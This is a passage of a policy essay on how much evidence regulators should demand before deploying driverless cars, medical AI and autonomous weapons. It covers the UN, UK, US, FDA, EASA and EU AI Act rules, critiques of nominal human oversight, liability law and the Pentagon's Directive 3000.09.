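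A simplified version shows why. Suppose driverless cars do a tenth of American driving, in which human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year. The cars start out 10% safer than people and improve by ten percentage points a year. They save 400 lives in the first year, 800 in the second and 14,400 over the eight years before they become 90% safer. A country that kept them off the road until then would lose those lives, even if its cars improved just as quickly in testing. If the cars need experience on public roads to improve, waiting would lose even more lives.

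But the result depends on the cars being 10% safer at the start. If they were 50% more dangerous and improved at the same pace, they would cause 4,800 extra deaths over the same eight years. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock shows how hard it would be to tell the two situations apart in advance. By their method, an 80% chance of confirming a 10% improvement in the death rate requires about 50 billion miles of driving. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need more than 200 years to cover that distance.

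In fairness to the RAND model, nobody would let dangerous cars run for eight years at that scale. A fleet doing a tenth of American driving would cause about 500 deaths a month instead of 330, and officials would notice quickly. Expanding the fleet in stages would limit the harm further. A 50% increase in deaths could go unnoticed for years in a small fleet, but it would mean far fewer extra deaths.

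Another objection is that if regulators accept weak evidence because the cars will improve, a company has less reason to fix problems before launch. Wagner and Carlan warn against setting low initial safety goals in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. A fatal crash could also turn the public against all driverless cars and delay safer ones, a harm that is hard to include in a model.

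The case for early deployment is strongest when easily gathered evidence already suggests a large improvement. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes far exceeds the 10% in the RAND model, so the model's early threshold is no longer relevant to Waymo's taxis on city streets. It is still relevant to newer companies and to driving on freeways or in snow, where there is much less evidence.

### How much safety people say they want

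Surveys suggest that many people want machines to be much safer than humans. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, a 2019 study, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some were asked about human drivers and others about self-driving vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerated equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than today's.

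Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with more than 4,500 participants. They attributed these partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver will see a self-driving car that is 30% safer than average as less safe than driving herself. This conclusion is correct if she has judged her own driving accurately. Many people could be right that they drive more safely than average, because a small number of dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate well above everyone else's.

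These surveys are a weak basis for setting a legal threshold. People have little sense of the difference between a death rate of one in 100,000 and one in a million, and their answers can change with the wording. The respondents were also judging hypothetical cars, and people may behave differently with real ones. Demand for Waymo's taxis shows that many people are willing to ride in them, but nearby pedestrians and cyclists have had no comparable way to accept or refuse the risk.

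## Approval and monitoring rules in civilian sectors

Pedestrians can't bargain with a taxi company over how safe its cars should be, so governments set safety rules on their behalf. The rules differ in what evidence a company needs before it can use a system, who checks that evidence, what the company must report afterwards and who can stop the system.

| Rules | Evidence before use | Who checks it | Reports afterwards | Who can stop the system |
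|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | Safety case, tests, audited safety management | A national approval authority | Serious incidents and system failures | The approval authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Proof that the car can drive itself safely and legally | The government | Safety information that the regulator requires | The government, by suspending authorisation |
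| US federal car rules | None specific to driving software | The manufacturer | Crashes | The federal regulator, by recall |
| US medical device rules | Anything from a comparison with an older device to clinical trials | The FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | The FDA, by recall |
| European aviation rules | Proof that the design meets detailed requirements | The aviation authority | Accidents and hazardous events | The aviation authority, by grounding aircraft |
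| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Risk management, technical records and a design people can oversee | An outside body or the developer, depending on the use | Serious incidents | National authorities |

### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted common rules for automated driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The cars covered include those that let the driver look away on a motorway but may ask for help later, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules do not cover driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

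The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. Regulation No. 185 suits places such as the European Union, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This version doesn't change any country's law by itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

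Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect in early 2027.

Under the draft UNECE regulation on automated driving systems, a manufacturer must write a safety case and let auditors examine its safety management system, meaning its processes for finding and controlling risks over the vehicle's life. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its simulator is credible. Each vehicle must also record safety data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

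The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't set a number. Under draft guidance, each manufacturer should explain how it worked out what such a driver would do, and no method is presumed better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). One company could use a computer model of an attentive driver and another could use crash statistics. This avoids forcing a poor measure on everyone, but the approval authority must judge whether a company has chosen the method that makes its cars look safest.

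The guidance is also flexible about the number of tests. An April 2026 proposal on testing a car's fallback removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Instead, it encourages manufacturers to justify the number they choose. If a company ran 30 tests and passed them all, the zero-failure bound would rule out only failure rates above about 10%. An authority that knows this can ask for more tests, but the proposed wording would not prompt it to do so.

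The drafters know of other gaps. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision. Another suggests possible requirements for how a car should behave when it expects remote support and doesn't get it, as happened to some Waymos in the San Francisco blackout. Japan has asked the group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash involving one (GlobalAutoRegs). A safety case that treats detection and planning as separate steps also wouldn't suit such a system.

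The duty to keep monitoring cars in service is probably the biggest advance, because it covers more than crashes. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large driving study. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. But crashes are so rare that even a good indicator will mostly give false alarms, and this measure may work less well for software than for human drivers.

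Countries can add detail to the UN framework. On 30 July 2026, China published a compulsory standard that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's delegate had told a UN meeting in January that the planned national rules were more detailed than the global draft (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

### Britain's company in place of a driver

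Traffic law assumes somebody is driving, a problem that vehicle standards don't address. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by requiring every self-driving vehicle to have an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. According to a UK government policy paper, this can be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture between them, and officials will check the company's reputation and finances. Its finances matter because a bankrupt company can't recall its cars or compensate anyone.

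While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the government can fine the company, order changes or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator is a crime for which senior managers can also be prosecuted. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as aviation accident investigators do.

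Before the Act, Britain's law reform bodies consulted on three possible safety standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents, and safer than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission recorded that some respondents thought all three were too low. Parliament chose careful and competent drivers as its benchmark.

Much of Britain's system is not yet in operation. Gardner noted in July 2026 that the government had yet to write the detailed regulations on authorisation, operator licences and monitoring. Britain's approach to responsibility is clearer than most, but it has no record of enforcement yet.

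### The American bill and its missing reader

The United States has no federal safety standard for how driving software behaves. The Trump administration is developing one, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, is also updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

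The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts after deployment. It has ordered companies to report crashes, and it can open a defect investigation even without a crash. It is now investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi that was already on the road in Austin. According to Bode, a writer openly hostile to Tesla, the company had not sought the kind of exemption from vehicle standards that Zoox obtained before launching its paid service.

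The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a company to have a safety case for every version of an automated driving system before selling it. The safety case would have to cover the hardware, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis and how the company decides that the system is safe enough. It would also have to explain how the car detects pedestrians, responds to school buses and reaches a safe stop.

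However, the company would have to give the government the safety case only if asked. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected at a hearing that nothing in the draft required companies to submit safety cases "routinely in any form". The bill's sponsor, Bob Latta, called its structure the "most nimble and narrowly targeted" way to regulate.

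Latta's approach follows American tradition and avoids overloading a small agency with documents every time a company updates its software. But while NHTSA can check whether an ordinary car meets a braking standard by buying one and testing it, it can't check a taxi fleet's hazard analysis that way. If it never asks for the safety case, people outside the company may never read it. The Nimrod's safety case was poor even though the people who wrote it knew that others would review it. A reasonable compromise would require companies to submit safety cases before the first driverless launch and after major changes, with random checks of the rest.

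The bill would improve crash statistics by requiring companies to report every quarter how far their automated systems had driven, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. This requirement would expire five years after the government issued the final reporting rule. Companies would also report deaths, hospital visits, airbag deployments, tow-aways and any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. They wouldn't have to report when their vehicles illegally passed a school bus or blocked traffic in a power cut.

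The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose maker has a safety case. States would keep control of traffic laws, registration, insurance and congestion, but courts would probably have to decide whether they could still suspend permits, as California did in 2023 when it took away Cruise's permission to run driverless cars. A federal rule spares companies from having to follow different state laws, which Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* describes as strict in some states and weak in others. But it could also stop the regulator most willing to act from doing so, leaving enforcement to a federal regulator that might not have read the safety case.

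A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. CongressDocket, a website that tracks legislation, still lists it at that stage. The full committee has since approved a broader car-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1.

### Medical devices and their updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more evidence for riskier devices. The riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. For moderate-risk devices, a company can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, it can use the "De Novo" route, in which the FDA reviews the device on its own merits and sets requirements for later products of the same type.

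IDx-DR went through the FDA's De Novo route in 2018, and competing eye-screening products then won clearance by comparison with existing ones. This saves effort, but small declines in sensitivity could add up over generations. If each new product were two percentage points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity would fall from 87% to 77% after five generations. The FDA limits this risk by requiring clinical performance data for each new eye-screening product.

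Software updates are a separate problem because a company may want to retrain its software long before it could finish another full review. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will test and introduce each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a company might plan to support a new retinal camera if sensitivity stays above 85% on 500 new patients. If the update passed that test, the company could release it without asking the FDA again, but adding a new disease would need another review.

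This is better than discarding all earlier evidence after an update or assuming the update is harmless, but its value depends on the tests. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a company tries 20 such changes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company therefore needs to record its failed attempts as well as the successful one, and avoid reusing the same test images so often that its software in effect learns them.

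After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices don't. Autonomous eye screening was designed for those offices, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of how often the software misses disease.

### Advice, decisions and a gap between regulators

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to a health professional generally isn't regulated as a medical device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can check the advice is an adequate safeguard. It doesn't depend on how often professionals do check, or how many errors they catch.

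Software that decides for a patient without a professional doesn't qualify for this exemption. It's also unclear who should regulate it, because the FDA reviews products, state boards license the people who practise medicine, and a program that renews prescriptions is a product doing a licensed person's job. Unless the regulators agree on who is responsible, the FDA could treat the program as medical practice and leave it to the states, while a state board has no authority over the program because it isn't a person.

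Utah's AI office let Doctronic's pilot go ahead, although most of the state's medical licensing board wanted to stop it. A state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law, which requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" for many drugs. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Requiring both would close the gap, because the FDA would have to examine the software as a product and the state would have to decide whether it may do a doctor's work.

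### Sandboxes

Utah's pilot is a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes certain rules for one company, for a limited time and under agreed conditions. In return, the government gets data on how the product works in practice. The EU AI Act requires member countries to provide sandboxes. Participating companies remain liable for harm they cause to others, but they avoid fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan in good faith.

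Under the SELF DRIVE Act, NHTSA could let companies carry paying passengers in test vehicles that don't meet ordinary standards, with limits on the number of cars, the mileage or the revenue to stop a test from becoming "de facto deployment". A bill in Washington, D.C., would have companies move from testing with safety drivers to driverless testing and then limited passenger service, with a cap of 800 vehicles across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

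Sandboxes make sense for systems whose safety depends on real use, because a cap limits the harm if early evidence is misleading. But people can mistake permission to experiment for proof of safety. The agency that invites companies in may also be reluctant to declare the experiment a failure.

The best protection is to write down in advance what result would end the trial. For example, a sandbox for prescription renewals could stop automatically if the software approved even one drug that a patient's record showed to be dangerous. Utah's contract with Doctronic sets no passing score, so officials can learn as they go but can also explain away a bad result.

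### Aviation's slower approach to machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provides information or suggests actions | Decides |
| 2 | Shares the work and may act automatically | Directs or oversees it and can take over |
| 3 | Decides and acts largely by itself | Can intervene only in limited circumstances, or not at all |

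In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover only Level 1 and 2 systems that finish learning before they enter service, and leave Level 3 for later. The proposal therefore offers no route to approval for a machine-learning system that flies passengers with nobody able to override it.

Aviation does allow some automation to act without human approval. Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious, but it is conventional software, which engineers can check against a specification. EASA is cautious about how software came to behave as it does, as well as how much it does alone. This approach fits the evidence on verification better than a rule based only on whether a human is present.

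This caution could lead to deaths if it delays a learned system that might detect a hazard both pilots and older software miss. But airliners are already so safe that a new system could worsen their average safety far more than it could improve it. The argument for early deployment is much stronger for cars, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans every year.

Aviation authorities delegate some of their checks, so official approval can include a good deal of self-certification by manufacturers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. This gave the FAA access to engineers who knew the aircraft well but depended on Boeing for their jobs.

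Aviation oversight is stronger after approval. European pilots, engineers and controllers must report significant safety events within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Several authorities can also act independently of one another. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Countries that accept each other's approvals for driverless cars would need to keep a similar power to act on new evidence.

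### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and Article 14 contains its main rule on human oversight. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, the developer must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
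- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it may not rule out autonomous eye screening. A clinic could have a specialist watch for unusual results, review a sample of patients' photographs and switch the software off if something looked wrong. But it is unclear whether this oversight would be "effective" for a patient whom the software wrongly cleared and whose photographs nobody reviewed.

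Htin argues that such laws require overseers to be present without ensuring that they can do the job. That is a little unfair to the Act, which requires training, authority and attention to automation bias. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and telling overseers about automation bias doesn't show that they have overcome it. A hospital could formally meet the requirements with a reviewer who misses half of the software's mistakes.

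Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or ships, which have their own safety laws. When the EU writes new technical rules for those sectors, it must take the Act's requirements into account. Medical devices are not treated this way, so much diagnostic AI falls under both medical law and the Act. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed giving medical devices the same treatment as those sectors. This would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but Article 14 would no longer apply directly to the people supervising diagnostic AI.

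A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, Article 14 shows what regulators want, but they cannot enforce it.

### The case against requiring a supervisor

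The technology policy scholar Ben Green makes the strongest argument against laws like this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that most people can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because officials can answer objections about its accuracy by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

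Green studied government decisions such as bail and welfare, but his argument also applies where nobody tested the human supervisors, as with the US Army's Patriot missiles. If the army had not assumed that operators would catch the software's errors, it might have had to fix the software or restrict its use.

Green would require the organisation to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the decision to use it. Applied strictly, these requirements could keep out software that is safer than the people it replaces, merely because nobody can supervise it well. A better rule for life-critical systems would let a company rely on a supervisor only to the extent that tests support. If tests showed that doctors catch 40% of the software's errors, the company could use that figure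 in its safety case. Without tests, it could claim no benefit from supervision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest operator takes the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that this blame protects the technology and the company behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots had to fly by hand. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying in such conditions.

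The Uber crash in Arizona followed the same pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, while Uber faced no criminal charges and settled with the victim's family. The operator pleaded guilty to a lesser offence in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some blame because she had been watching television, but the people who had chosen to remove the car's other safeguards were much less directly involved in the crash.

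### Why a named person can still be useful

Even if human oversight catches few errors, a named person can give reasons for a decision, hear an objection and reverse a mistake. When software refuses a patient's renewal, the patient needs someone who can listen to an explanation that doesn't fit the program's questions. Under European data protection law, when an organisation is allowed to make an important decision about someone entirely by machine, that person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

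Legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have shown that people in a decision process can have many roles besides correcting errors, such as slowing the process down, handling emergencies or taking responsibility. Another role is the "warm body", who does little more than satisfy a rule by being present. Htin wants courts to distinguish this role from meaningful oversight. A law that requires "a human in the loop" without specifying the person's role encourages companies to supply a warm body.

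The right to contest a decision is most valuable when there is time to reverse it. It helps a patient who can't get a renewal, but not a pedestrian whom a car has already hit. A patient whom screening software wrongly clears may not know there is anything to contest. Accountability is still useful in those cases, but the named person doesn't have to be the one nearest the machine. A senior manager who can delay a launch, hire more staff or ground a fleet is a much better choice than a remote assistant with seconds to respond.

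### Making developers and operators pay

Liability law decides who compensates the victim. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Many American courts and scholars express this with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, in which a precaution is reasonable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is its cost, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose a clinic could have a specialist re-read a sample of the photographs that its software clears, at a cost of $10,000 a year. If this would prevent one case of blindness every 20 years and a court values that loss at $1 million, the expected benefit is $50,000 a year. Failing to do it would be negligent. If it would prevent only one case in 200 years, the benefit falls to $5,000 and the clinic could reasonably refuse. The difficulty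 is that nobody knows *P* without re-reading some photographs in the first place.

Htin points out that the formula can fail completely for a doctor. If hospitals buy AI because it detects patterns that people can't see, no reasonable amount of effort would let the doctor check it. The doctor then isn't negligent, and the patient may get no compensation unless someone else is liable.

He proposes sharing the duty between the organisation using the AI and its developers. The organisation would have to design the supervisor's job around what people can do, and train staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their product is robust, and both would have to monitor it and report failures. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard.

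The presumption is sensible because the developer has the records and the best chance of preventing the fault. But letting a company escape liability by following a standard is risky if the standard mostly requires documents. The Nimrod's operators had a safety case, and it did not prevent the accident. Courts should treat compliance as evidence of care but still ask whether the company dealt with the danger that caused the harm.

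Another approach is strict liability, under which the manufacturer of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the manufacturer was careful. Htin worries that this would discourage innovation and that it is better suited to products that don't change. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly addresses the second concern. It treats software as a product and can hold manufacturers liable for defects introduced by later updates. A court can presume a defect or its link to the injury if the victim shows that it was likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

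A 2018 British law simplifies compensation for road crashes by requiring the insurer of an insured self-driving car to pay the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the sensor, the driving software or an update. Following the SELF DRIVE Act's safety-case rules wouldn't exempt a company from liability at common law, so it could still be sued.

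Courts can divide responsibility between a person and a company. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a woman, and put most of the blame on the driver. He had been using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires supervision, and had looked down to find his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment, and Tesla said it would appeal. A company whose cars have no driver would find it harder to shift the blame to someone else.

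The American Medical Association says developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. The company behind IDx-DR has said that it does. Liability gives developers a financial reason to find errors before they harm patients, and an insurer that covers many clinics may notice a pattern that no single clinic would see.

However, liability works only if someone can connect the harm to the system. The UN rules should help with cars by requiring them to record safety data in a standard format. A patient whom screening software wrongly cleared must rely on whatever records the clinic kept to make that connection. A private settlement may also compensate a family but keep other companies and the public from learning what went wrong.

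## Testing and human control of autonomous weapons

Most civilian safety rules don't apply to the armed forces. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Each military therefore largely decides for itself how much test evidence a weapon needs. Weapons are also harder to test than driverless taxis. Testers can count the injuries a taxi causes, since it should never hurt anyone, but weapons are meant to destroy things and kill people, so testers have to judge whether each attack was on the right target.

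### Why weapons are so hard to test

Bad weather doesn't get worse because a car handles it badly, but an enemy who finds a weapon's weak point will exploit it.

Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1 object in 1,000 in ordinary scenes, but 1 in 5 when the enemy uses a certain kind of decoy. If that decoy appears in 0.1% of test scenes, the measured error rate is about 1.2 in 1,000. If the enemy then puts decoys in half of all scenes, the rate rises to about 100 in 1,000, more than 80 times higher, although the weapon hasn't changed. Importance sampling can't solve this, because it requires knowing how common each situation will be, and the enemy decides that after the test. Testers can appoint a team to play the enemy, but the test will then cover only the tricks that team thinks of.

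Wartime records are also poor. Police can inspect the car and talk to witnesses after a taxi crash, but the site of a strike may be behind enemy lines, and the best evidence may be the weapon's own sensor data. If the weapon mistook a water truck for a missile launcher, its log will record a destroyed launcher. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes, and investigators reach 100 of the sites and find five mistakes. An estimated error rate of 5% is reasonable if they chose the sites at random, but they probably went where it was safe or where someone had complained. The same gaps make it hard to measure how often soldiers hit the wrong target, so there is no good human benchmark either.

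Militaries keep most test results secret, partly because an enemy could use a published list of weaknesses to decide which decoys to build. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the results. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department couldn't comment on its review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Much of what the public knows about the Patriot missile system's tendency to misclassify aircraft came out only after it had shot down friendly ones.

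The hardest problem is that an attack can be unlawful even when the weapon hits exactly what it aimed at. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Testers can partly measure how well a weapon distinguishes civilians from combatants by staging scenes with people whose status they know. But a person's status can change in seconds. A soldier who surrenders gains legal protection, and recognising surrender may depend on understanding a gesture in context, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

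Testers have no agreed set of correct answers for proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose destroying a bridge would probably kill three civilians. Whether that is excessive depends on how much the bridge matters to the commander's plan, which may have changed that morning. Testers could ask ten military lawyers to judge such cases and score the software against the majority, but a high score would show only that it agrees with those lawyers.

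### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest public text appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks, and the 2023 revision left it unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the new text doesn't clarify the phrase.

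The wording allows a person to exercise judgment before launch. For example, a commander might send a drone to attack any tanks it finds in an empty stretch of desert during the next hour. The commander has made a judgment about the place, time and type of target, even though nobody approves each attack. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which suggests closer control over the attack itself but is also vague. To test either standard, testers need to define it in measurable terms, such as how long the operator has to decide, what the operator can see and what share of wrong targets the operator stops.

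The testing rules require realistic tests that include "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request more input from an operator. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.

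Engineers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Quick reprogramming helps against an enemy who keeps inventing decoys, but each change makes earlier test results a less reliable guide to how the weapon will behave. The directive therefore requires further testing after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work. In a war, the need for this testing will conflict with pressure to install updates immediately.

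None of these rules includes a number. The directive has a senior official oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't set any. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Allowing for some failures makes sense, because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong target, but the definition lets the military decide how many are acceptable. It also counts only unintended attacks, so if a commander chooses the wrong building and the weapon hits it, the weapon has not failed.

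### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The reviewers check the testing, the controls, the operators' training and the legal review. Many weapons are exempt:

| Weapon | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
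| Selects its own targets under supervision, to defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from fast or massed attacks | No, if it targets equipment |
| Selects its own targets under supervision, to defend deployed drones or other uncrewed craft | No, if it targets equipment |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it |

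Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, testing and legal review. The exemption for local defence is hard to avoid, but the "equipment" these weapons target can have people inside. An air-defence battery like Patriot would seem to qualify, and in 2003 Patriot batteries killed crew members of friendly aircraft.

The 2023 text clarifies that an operator can select a group of targets only if it is a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too broad, so a weapon that hunts for such tanks by itself counts as autonomous.

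It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, which the directive allows "in cases of urgent military need". Congress's defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

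The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it doesn't cover police, border forces, or the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

### The push for speed in 2026

President Trump's June 2026 order gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI and calls for rigorous testing, a test range for national security AI and standard test methods. Officials may classify some of those methods.

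The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon with a person on the loop would meet that definition even if that person never approved an attack.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reported that commanders will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Combat is the most realistic test, and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly a drone can become obsolete. But combat is a poor experiment because nobody controls the conditions, records are patchy and failures kill people.

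The command is still only a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. People who want to use a weapon have a reason to be lenient when they test it.

A memo Hegseth signed two days earlier speeds up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and approvers will give interim permission when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Delay can lead to deaths when drones are attacking a base, and the targets are mostly machines, but having to justify a rejection may make officials more likely to approve a request.

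### Targeting aids and the person who clicks "approve"

A targeting aid suggests what to attack, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The difference matters because a person using an aid has a chance to stop every wrong attack, though they may not always do so.

In 2024, +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to the report, officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target, and the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts checked targets independently.

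Even if those figures are wrong, they help show what a short check can do. One officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 167 hours at ten minutes each. If 100 of the names were wrong and the quick check caught a quarter of them, 75 mistaken attacks would go ahead even though a human had approved each one. Automation bias makes a low catch rate quite plausible.

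The directive classes a weapon that finds and ranks targets as semi-autonomous if an operator makes the final selection, so the weapon doesn't need senior review. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software that picks targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons alone would still allow an operator to approve a target after a 20-second check.

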